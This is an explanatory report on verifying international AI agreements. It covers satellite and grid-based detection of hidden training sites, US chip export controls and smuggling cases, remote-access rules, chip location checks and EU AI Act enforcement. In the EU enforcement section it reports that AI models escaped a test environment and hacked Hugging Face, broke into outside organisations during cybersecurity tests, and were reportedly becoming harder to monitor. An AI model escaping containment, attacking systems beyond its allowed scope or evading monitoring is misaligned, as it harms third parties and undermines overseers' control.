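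Infrared images can add evidence that a site is in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says that a data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day because its chips run constantly. But it also warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Drones with thermal cameras can take images from closer range if the country they fly over allows it.

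### What remains hidden at a known site

Even a complete survey of a building may not reveal who is using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud companies, and Epoch AI notes that the arrangement for a given data centre is often secret. No image can show which model the chips are training, what data they are processing, or whether the developer tested the model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

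Intercepted network traffic adds little to the search. During training, chips constantly exchange updates, but Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this traffic stays inside the data centre. Only modest, intermittent traffic crosses the boundary, such as a dataset coming in or a saved copy of the model going out, and an operator can remove even that clue.

People can report things that instruments miss, such as an engineer who might know which model is in training and which safety tests the company skipped. Suppliers also know about sites, because a data centre needs many specialised components besides chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that suppliers' public statements and private records could help to reveal undeclared data centres. Both sources reveal less about small sites, which employ fewer people and buy less equipment. A foreign state that relies on informants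 also faces the disclosure dilemma.

### Chips with an owner but no address

Researchers can also try to work out where AI chips went after they were sold. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates total sales from chipmakers' revenue, then divides the chips among buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

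Researchers could link 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to specific companies this way. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown. They expect that further work could trace most of these chips, leaving about a million unaccounted for, which would be a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

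The bound is least useful for China, where a foreign verifier would need it most. Epoch AI groups the chips it infers went to Chinese companies into a single category and excludes smuggled chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* includes smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. It estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. That range spans 3 million H100-equivalents, thirty times the size of a cluster with 100,000 H100s.

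Researchers have become much better at locating chips. The 15% figure that Koopmanschap and Barten use dates from November 2025, when Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. By September 2026, Epoch AI had located an estimated 44% of global AI compute at 86 sites. By late November, its list had grown to 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power, and on 3 December it put its coverage at 46%.

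The 90% confidence interval around that last figure runs from 30% to 79%, because the researchers are unsure of both the world total and the number of chips at each site. The database concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, most of them in the United States, and many smaller data centres belong to well-known companies, so the remaining half does not consist of secret facilities. The rise from 15% shows that a small team can find more by searching harder. It is weaker evidence about sites whose owners want to hide them, since most owners on the list made no attempt to do so.

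### Why small sites are the weak point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of a compute limit into three tasks for inspectors: preventing violations on monitored chips, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They then consider how well inspectors could do each task as the compute needed for a violation falls.

If nobody can establish what a facility is computing with chips that inspectors already monitor, the inspectors can cut its power as a crude last resort. If tracking of new chips failed, the parties could halt production at the few companies it depends on. ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Both measures would still work if the limit were low, although enforcing it would cost more.

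Finding hidden chips has no such last resort, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that it is the first part of verification to fail. As sites get smaller, they look more like ordinary buildings, and there are more ordinary buildings to rule out.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling equipment | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Mostly on much larger buildings |
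| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such a small building stands out. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a shipping container and has nothing unusual on the outside.

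Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They base this on one open analysis by the researcher Joshua Clymer, who built software to recognise data centres in satellite images. The software identified every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. Four misses are weak evidence for a precise threshold, and an intelligence agency with sharper images might do better. The detection rate also does not show how many factories and warehouses the software would mistake for data centres in a search of a whole country.

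The threshold applies to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to hide. They acknowledge that their evidence on concealment is sparse.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found that infrared cameras would probably not detect a working data centre on the seabed except in shallow, calm water. But building one would require large pressure vessels, which few countries can make, and specialised cable-laying ships, of which only about 60 exist. Other countries can monitor the shipyards and the ships using satellites and ship-tracking systems. Maintenance would be another severe obstacle, because many common faults in large chip clusters need a technician on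 site. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, unexpected problems interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. Teague and colleagues judge underwater sites less likely than underground or disguised ones on land.

Their findings suggest that a state watching from outside has its best chance during construction, as it did with silos. Once a site is running, the state has few other tools it can use alone. Aircraft need permission to enter the airspace, and power monitoring needs the local utility's help. Vibration and noise sensors have to be near the suspected building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but not search a country.

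### How big a secret training run has to be

Whether satellites could catch a forbidden training run depends partly on how long the developer is willing to wait. The number of chips it needs is

chips = FLOP / (speed × utilisation × seconds),

where speed is the most operations that one chip can perform per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it achieves in practice. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, applies this to a run of 10^27 FLOP. An H100 can perform 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second at the low numerical precision that developers often use for training. With 40% utilisation and 740 days of uninterrupted work, the calculation is

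10^27 / (1.979 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 740 × 86,400) ≈ 19,800 chips.

Each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws about 1.6 kilowatts, so the whole site would draw about 32 megawatts (MW), as much as 26,000 American homes. That is well above the 10 MW at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

Parshall chose about two years because a longer run would not be worth starting, since a developer that began later with better chips and algorithms would overtake it. The two-year figure assumes that a treaty has already slowed this progress. At today's pace, the longest run worth starting lasts about four and a half months, and completing 10^27 FLOP in that time would take roughly 107,000 H100s and 170 MW. A treaty that slowed AI progress would therefore also allow a cheat to take longer over a secret run and use a smaller site.

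The same sum gives much smaller sites for smaller runs.

| Training run | H100s needed over 740 days | Power, including cooling | Reliably visible to satellites? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^27 FLOP | 19,800 | 32 MW | Yes, if not concealed |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,980 | 3.2 MW | No |
| 10^25 FLOP | 198 | 0.3 MW | No |

Ten thousand H100s running for the full 740 days would complete about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international rules, four of which would forbid training runs above a fixed size. Two set the limit at 10^27 FLOP, one at 10^25 and one at 10^24. Satellites could help to enforce the 10^27 limit, but a developer could exceed either of the lower limits many times over at a site that satellites would probably miss. Newer chips make this problem worse because they do more work per unit of electricity.

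### Searching through the electricity grid

A developer could also divide a large training run among many small sites. Each would train its own copy of the model and occasionally exchange updates with the others. Satellites would be of little help in finding such a network, so Parshall studied whether electricity records could expose it.

The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s, the threshold for registration under one draft treaty. The servers draw about 16 kW and cooling adds roughly 60%, for a total of about 26 kW. That is around 20 times what an average American household uses, so the site would be hard to miss on a home's electricity meter. Businesses are harder to rule out. Of the 5.9 million commercial buildings in the United States, Parshall estimates that 943,000 average more than 25 kW.

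How steadily a building uses electricity helps narrow the search. A building's load factor is its average load divided by its peak load. A typical business that closes at night has a load factor of about 0.5, while a training site that runs around the clock comes close to 1. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. Most of the sample were university and public buildings, so the share may differ among factories and cold stores. Even so, a training site with its own meter would belong to a small group that inspectors could visit.

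Utilities already find hidden loads of this size. By the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, at sites that Parshall estimates each used about as much power as 16 AI chips. The public utility, BC Hydro, installed smart meters and later compared the electricity flowing into each part of its network with the total on customers' bills. It credits the programme with cutting theft by more than 80%, although much of the decline came before the network-wide comparison began. This comparison finds only electricity that nobody pays for. A utility would notice a secret training site that paid its bills only if a regulator asked it to look for the site's pattern of electricity use.

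Meter data cannot directly expose a site that shares a meter with a much larger customer. Inspectors would have to visit some of the premises large enough to mask it, and they could choose them at random. Suppose that N premises are large enough and k of them contain a hidden site. If inspectors visit n premises, any one hidden site escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all of them escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^k. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, this has to equal 0.05, which gives

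n = N(1 − 0.05^(1/k)).

In an illustrative case with 100,000 premises and 300 hidden sites, inspectors who choose premises at random need about 1,000 visits, or 1% of the premises, for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site. They need about 9,500 visits if there are 30 hidden sites, and about 63,000 if there are three. Spreading a run over more sites therefore makes it easier for inspectors to find one of them.

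Parshall estimates that about 235,000 sites in the United States could mask a 16-chip cluster, and assumes that inspectors have two years to find one.

| Secret run | 16-chip sites needed | Inspections a year if inspectors know the size of the sites | Inspections a year if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 13 | 24,100 | 40,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 131 | 2,650 | 6,750 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,313 | 270 | 800 |

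For comparison, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration inspects about 30,000 workplaces a year. Parshall says the inspection load in many scenarios is of that order, but it approaches or exceeds that number only for the smallest run, and the larger runs would need far fewer inspections. The larger runs would also involve more people, because each 16-chip site needs a technician about once a year and every host business might notice the unusual equipment.

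The true number of inspections needed is probably higher. The table assumes that inspectors always recognise a hidden site when they visit one. If they recognise only half, they need at least twice as many visits, and repeat visits may not help much because the next inspector may well miss what the first one missed. The table also assumes that meter data expose every site whose host is too small to mask it. Parshall tested a very simple screen that looked for lasting jumps in monthly electricity use, and it missed 17% to 26% of such sites. Allowing for those misses roughly doubles the number of inspections.

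Faster measurements might reduce the misses, because a chip's power use rises and falls with each step of training. In tests on recordings from two Californian campuses, Parshall could often detect this rhythm some distance up the line from the building. But one false alarm a day on each of the roughly 200,000 local distribution lines in the United States would add up to six million a month, far more than any inspectorate could follow up. The study also leaves out sites that generate their own electricity.

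### Why a foreign state cannot run the same search

Grid monitoring would suit a government that suspects a private company of hiding a data centre from it. Collecting meter data raises privacy questions even domestically. Parshall leaves these aside, but notes that American law protects businesses less strictly than homes. A government can order its own country's utilities to hand over records and, with a warrant, can send inspectors into a factory. It has neither power abroad, so the United States cannot demand meter readings from a utility in Inner Mongolia, and China cannot inspect a randomly chosen warehouse in Ohio.

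The foreign state would also need to trust the data it obtained. Parshall limits the conclusion to a "domestic case" in which the inspector trusts the measurements. A government that runs the secret project itself may control the utility, the meters and the register of business premises from which inspectors draw their sample. It could then report that it had carried out 2,650 inspections and found nothing, and other states would have no independent evidence that this was true. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

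Two states could agree to change this. They could install meters, examined beforehand by experts from both sides, at the main junctions of each grid and send the readings to both capitals. They could also let foreign inspectors, rather than the host country, draw the random sample of large electricity users and join the visits. Either step would extend the trade-off between transparency and security to the whole economy, because it would reveal much more than the location of AI chips. Detailed grid data could help an enemy plan an attack on the power supply, and a random sample would sooner or later include an arms factory.

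A high limit on compute would require much less access than a low one. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide. It was probably too low even then, and many more have opened since, but inspectors could still visit every site on a list of that length. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests combining satellite and infrared images with inspections of suspicious sites. At declared data centres, inspectors could also compare the building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, much as the IAEA does at nuclear facilities. Satellites can narrow a foreign state's search to a manageable list of large buildings, but its inspectors still need permission to go inside. If the limit is so low that 16 chips matter, the list grows to hundreds of thousands of premises in the United States alone, and a foreign state cannot draw it up without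 the host government's records.

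## US chip export controls: checking a rule on foreign soil

The United States restricts the supply of advanced AI chips to China and tries to enforce the restriction in countries where its officials have no police powers. This is the main current attempt by one country to check compliance with an AI-related rule abroad. It should be easier than checking most AI rules, because the original restriction concerns who receives a physical object, not what it computes. But American officials need other governments' permission to inspect the chips, and smugglers have moved an unknown number of them to China. Since November 2026 the controls have also covered chips that Chinese companies use remotely over the internet.

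### Who may receive a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs the export controls, has required a licence since October 2022 to send the most capable AI chips to China. The requirement still applies after a chip's first sale, because American law also covers shipments from one foreign country to another and transfers between companies inside a foreign country. A trader in Kuala Lumpur who has never visited the United States can therefore break American law by sending a server containing these chips to China without a licence.

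Since November 2023, sellers have also needed a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. To comply, a seller must know who ultimately owns its customer. BIS restated the rule in May 2026. Quartz (2026) reported that the question at the time was whether Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia had used subsidiaries there to obtain chips from Nvidia, the dominant American designer, without the necessary licences.

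In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to judge applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* sets out some of the conditions. The exporter must show that the computing power it sends there will not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. It must also confirm that the chips will not go to military users, describe how the buyer will keep such users from logging in remotely, and list any intended remote users in China and certain other countries. BIS would have to look inside a Chinese company to confirm most of these details other than the sales figures.

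### Visiting the customer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs end-use checks on some buyers before it grants a licence and on some after the goods arrive. In a pre-licence check, officials try to confirm that the buyer is a genuine business with a plausible need for the goods. In a post-shipment verification, they visit the buyer and ask to see what it received. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains why these checks fail. Officials may find nobody at the address on the export documents. The host government may ignore their request or keep postponing the visit. Or the recipient may be unable to produce the goods, or any papers showing where they went.

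BIS has posted only about a dozen export control officers abroad, and they check machine tools, aircraft parts and other controlled goods as well as chips. A single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia (Grunewald and Fist, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Center for a New American Security, 2025). Much of the suspected smuggling passes through that region.

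More officers would help, but an end-use check starts from a name and address on an export document, so it tests what nuclear inspectors call correctness, not completeness. If a Malaysian company declares 500 servers, an officer can confirm that 500 servers are in its data hall, but has no list of the servers that smugglers bought through companies nobody suspects. The officer also sees the servers only on the day of the visit, and the company can move them the following week.

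### What happens when the host government refuses

US officials cannot inspect a factory in China without the Chinese government's cooperation. In April 2004 the US Commerce Department and China's Ministry of Commerce exchanged letters on how end-use visits would work. US officials send their requests to the ministry, which arranges the visits and sends its own officials along. This arrangement gives the United States access but lets China influence the timing and length of visits. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former senior Commerce official, told Export Compliance Daily (2022) that the ministry routinely constrained the checks and sometimes allowed only half a day for one.

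In October 2022 BIS introduced a penalty for such obstruction, using two existing lists. The Unverified List names companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. Sellers cannot use licence exemptions when they deal with a listed company, and must get a signed statement from it before shipping goods that need no licence. The Entity List is harsher. Sellers need a licence for any goods BIS specifies in a company's entry, and BIS often refuses it. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes a memorandum that set a timetable linking the two lists. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS begins to put the company on the Unverified List. If the government prevents it for another 60 days, BIS begins to move the company to the Entity List.

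The accompanying rule lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) list a company because of its government's conduct, even if the company has done nothing wrong. BIS reasons that it cannot prevent goods from being diverted without timely checks, so a company it cannot visit is a significant risk. On the day the policy began, BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List, including the memory chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies and several universities. The listing gave each of them a reason to press the Chinese government to allow inspections.

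The first results differed between China and Russia. Checks in China increased, and a client alert from the law firm Wiley, *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*, reports that BIS removed 27 entities from the Unverified List after verifying them. Russia did not cooperate, and BIS moved nine Russian entities to the Entity List, its first use of the new rule, according to LexBlog. The threat probably worked better on China because Chinese companies still bought a lot of American technology, while the US had already cut off most such sales to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. But two countries are limited evidence, and pandemic restrictions had also made visits to China difficult before the end of 2022.

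End-use checks are therefore a form of cooperative verification, although the United States wrote the rule alone. The host government grants access because refusing would harm its own interests. This access lets an officer visit a declared address in China but doesn't help the officer find undeclared ones.

### How many chips get through

In the best-known estimate of smuggling, from the CNAS study, Grunewald and Fist put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because outsiders know so little, and the two had to work from press reports of smuggling and assumptions about how much goes unreported.

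The uncertainty matters because a government that cannot tell whether 10,000 or 140,000 chips got through does not know whether its export controls are mostly working or failing. If all the chips were H100s and a single developer had them, a training run of 10^27 FLOP would take about four years with 10,000 chips and about three and a half months with 140,000. The actual chips were of several types and went to many buyers, so neither figure describes a real project.

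Court cases give firmer evidence about methods. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that its Operation Gatekeeper investigation had led to guilty pleas from a Texas company and its owner in connection with a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. Prosecutors said that others in the network bought chips through front companies and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand. In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. They alleged that the group set out dummy servers to convince auditors that the real ones were still there. If a court agrees, the case will show that auditors can be deceived even when they visit the right building.

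These cases show that smuggling happens, but not how much, because prosecutors know only about the schemes they have found. The cases also relied heavily on powers that the United States has at home. American investigators can search a warehouse in Texas, obtain bank records and offer a defendant a plea bargain, but they cannot do any of this in Shenzhen.

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were taking computers containing Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) notes that he had long denied this and was acknowledging it in public for the first time. Senators from both parties questioned him about what he knew of the diversion, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026).

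Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips for its data centres. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia inspected the data centres and, Huang said, got the impression that Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed badly needed Nvidia's chips, so Nvidia could ask to see them and punish a refusal, but it still did not find out what was in the boxes.

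Megaspeed and Nvidia have denied wrongdoing. Huang testified that he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China, and after the hearing the company said he had made clear that it complied with export law. According to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. These statements are compatible with large-scale smuggling, because a seller can obey the law without knowing where its chips end up. Nvidia sells chips to computer manufacturers, which build them into systems for data centres and cloud companies, and Huang said he believed the diversion happened further down this chain.

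### Renting a chip instead of shipping it

A Chinese developer can use a chip without owning it or bringing it into China, by renting computing power from a data centre in Malaysia, sending its data there and downloading the finished model. This was legal for years. BIS concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). At the Huang hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, mentioned reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

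Since 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre has needed a licence if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly likely, so a supplier cannot avoid the requirement by deliberately not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters and data centres to investigate their customers, including any indirect owners.

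The threshold for "significant" is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the values it works with. For an H100 working with 8-bit values, that is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold works out at

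12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s.

Satellites would not help enforce this. If a Chinese customer rents 760 of the 50,000 chips in a publicly known data centre, nothing about the building changes. An inspector who visits will still find every chip at its declared address with its lawful owner.

| | Shipping a chip | Renting a chip |
|---|---|---|
| What crosses the border | A server with a serial number | Data and login details |
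| Who keeps the records | Customs, freight companies, buyer and seller | Mainly the data centre operator |
| What a visit can show | Whether the server is there | Only that the server is there, whoever uses it |
| Time needed to change user | Days or weeks | Minutes |

The main source of evidence is thus the operator, which earns money from the customer it is supposed to investigate. The customer may also be a middleman. A company in Singapore could rent the chips and resell access to a developer in Beijing, and only the Singapore company's name would appear in the operator's records. Huang told the senators, in effect, that such users are not his customers, and said that finding out who they are is a problem for the whole world.

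BIS anticipated some of the ways around the rule. Morrison Foerster explains that the threshold also applies to the combined computing power of linked data centres, which share work and data as a single system. The controls also cover a change of use after delivery, so an operator that takes on a large Chinese customer a year later may need a licence. Enforcing either provision requires information that is hard to get. Suppose a developer rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators and connects them itself. The ten sites might count as linked, but the operators might not know about one another.

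One exemption from the licence requirement covers commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. BIS considers these less dangerous than advanced AI models. But the same chips can do both jobs, and a Chinese company that runs a shopping site may also develop AI models. To apply the exemption reliably, the operator would have to establish what its customer's programs do, and BIS would have to believe the operator. Harack and colleagues identified the same difficulty with computation in general.

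It is too early to measure the rule's effect. Data centres that were already providing significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS now also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

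### Measuring where a chip is

Engineers have proposed a way to check a chip's location without visiting it. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns the result, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t, the distance d between them is at most

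d = ct / 2,

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres a second. For a round trip of 10 milliseconds (ms), the chip can be no more than 300,000 × 0.010 / 2 = 1,500 km away. Light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre, which reduces the distance to about 1,000 km, and cables rarely run straight. A cautious Verifier would still use the higher figure, because radio links can be faster than fibre.

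Suppose the trusted server is in Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away and the mainland is further, so a chip that replies within 10 ms can't be in either. Near the Chinese border, the time limit has to be shorter. Hanoi is under 150 km from China, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about a millisecond to rule China out. Using servers in several cities can narrow down the chip's location further.

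An operator can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A quick reply therefore proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little, since a chip in Singapore with a poor connection may look the same as one in Shenzhen. A chip that sends no reply may be broken, switched off or in China. Somebody has to visit the site to find out, which again requires the host country's permission.

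The proof also depends on protecting the key. If smugglers could extract it, a cheap device in Singapore could reply in place of a chip in China. Location checks could make smuggling harder, but they don't address remote use. A chip that stays in Malaysia will pass every test even while a Chinese company rents it.

Nvidia has built its own location software, called Fleet Intelligence. Huang told the Senate that the company had deployed it to help detect and prevent smuggling. He added that not every customer or country would necessarily accept it, according to Mollman and Feldman. Smugglers have an obvious reason to refuse optional software. However, if nearly all honest customers accepted it, a refusal would be a useful warning.

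The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for exported advanced chips and require sellers to report signs of diversion. Compulsory checks would close the gap left by refusals, but they could increase foreign buyers' distrust. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. Location checks could also reveal to Washington where a foreign army keeps its computers, a small example of the transparency-security trade-off. Reporting only whether a chip is outside China, not its exact position, could reduce this conflict.

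### What control of supply can replace

A country that dominates the supply of something valuable can obtain access that other countries cannot. It can also act without first proving a violation, which the Verifier in a missile treaty cannot do. If BIS cannot check a buyer, it can refuse the next licence, so the buyer has to show that it is trustworthy or go without chips.

The United States applies the same pressure to whole countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that countries that tolerate evasion of the remote-access rule may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. In the deterrence condition p > G / (G + L), such threats raise L, the loss from being caught. If the loss is nineteen times the gain, any chance of detection above 5% is enough to deter cheating. A dominant supplier might therefore manage with very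 imperfect monitoring, which is a good reason to think the United States can enforce chip rules better than any other state.

But the formula assumes that whoever gains from cheating also bears the loss. A smuggler using a shell company can close it and open another, while honest businesses in the host country bear the penalties. The host government may then police its traders more strictly, as Washington hopes, but it would need its own investigators and evidence to succeed. The United States also has to be fairly sure before it punishes a friendly country, so false alarms remain a problem.

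American control of supply also depends on others and may not last. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most advanced chips using Dutch machines, so the United States needs its partners to cooperate. Refusing future sales does not take away the chips a buyer already has. Chips that Huawei sells in place of Nvidia's fall outside the American system, and heavy-handed use of the controls gives buyers a reason to switch.

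Even a supplier with complete control over sales, which knew the owner and location of every chip, would not know whether a customer was training a model above an agreed limit or had skipped a safety test. It could demand monitoring equipment inside the data centre as a condition of sale, but then it would be using its market power to obtain cooperative verification. This pressure may give American officials more information about data centres that depend on American chips, but it gives China none about what developers in the United States are computing.

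## The EU AI Act: one regulator, developers in other countries

The European Union can put pressure on foreign AI companies because they want its customers, much as the United States can because they want its chips. Under the EU's AI Act, a regulator in Brussels can question developers in California or Hangzhou about how they trained and tested the models they sell in Europe. The regulator can learn a good deal about those models this way, but it depends largely on what the developers tell it about training, internal use and accidents.

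### How the Act reaches companies abroad

The Act's rules for model developers cover general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. The rules apply to any provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A company in San Francisco that sells a customer in Lyon access to its model over the internet has the same duties as a company in Paris.

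Providers must write technical documentation, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of their training data. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk, meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the European market. These providers must test their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack.

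The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of crossing that threshold. The Commission depends on the provider's own figure for training compute, because a training run of that size can fit into a site too small for satellites to find reliably.

Under Article 54, a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before releasing a model there. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model carries systemic risk. The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the regulator's requests. If it believes that the provider is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the regulator why. The regulator therefore has a contact in its jurisdiction, but that contact holds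 the documentation, while the model, the logs and the engineers stay abroad.

### From written questions to a recall

The AI Office, a department of the Commission, enforces these rules. Under Article 91, it can demand the provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If that information is insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92 or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which customers' software sends requests to a model, or through other technical means, including source code. Article 92 does not explicitly mention weights, so a provider might dispute a demand for them.

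Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Under Article 101 it can fine a provider up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €500 million. It can impose these fines on a provider that withholds documents, refuses access to the model or gives misleading answers, even if the model is harmless. None of these articles gives officials the right to enter a developer's offices or data centres.

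The Digital Omnibus, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028 but did not delay the powers over general-purpose models. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Gao (2026) confirms that Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 became enforceable on 2 August 2026, a year after the providers' duties began.

### Enforcement since August 2026

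The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. The requests went to more than 30 companies. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) describes one set of requests about safety and another, about copyright and transparency, aimed especially at companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks or had not published a summary of their training data.

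A more serious case began with accidents that summer. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic then disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company's blog post.

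In September a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, but the Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The AI Office then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, relaying Euronews). The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

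By 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. Four months after gaining its powers, the AI Office had not moved beyond written questions to the two companies, which were its main source of evidence about the incidents.

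### Six levels of access to a developer

A regulator could in principle do much more than send written questions. With more intrusive access, it can check compliance with more of a developer's duties, though no single form of access is enough to check them all.

| Access | A duty it can verify | A duty it cannot verify |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | To publish a summary of the training data | To make that summary accurate |
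| Answers to questions | To have technical documentation | To report every serious incident |
| Interface | To keep safeguards working on the released model, in the cases tested | To identify all of the model's dangerous abilities |
| Weights or code | To document the model's design and size correctly | To document its training compute correctly |
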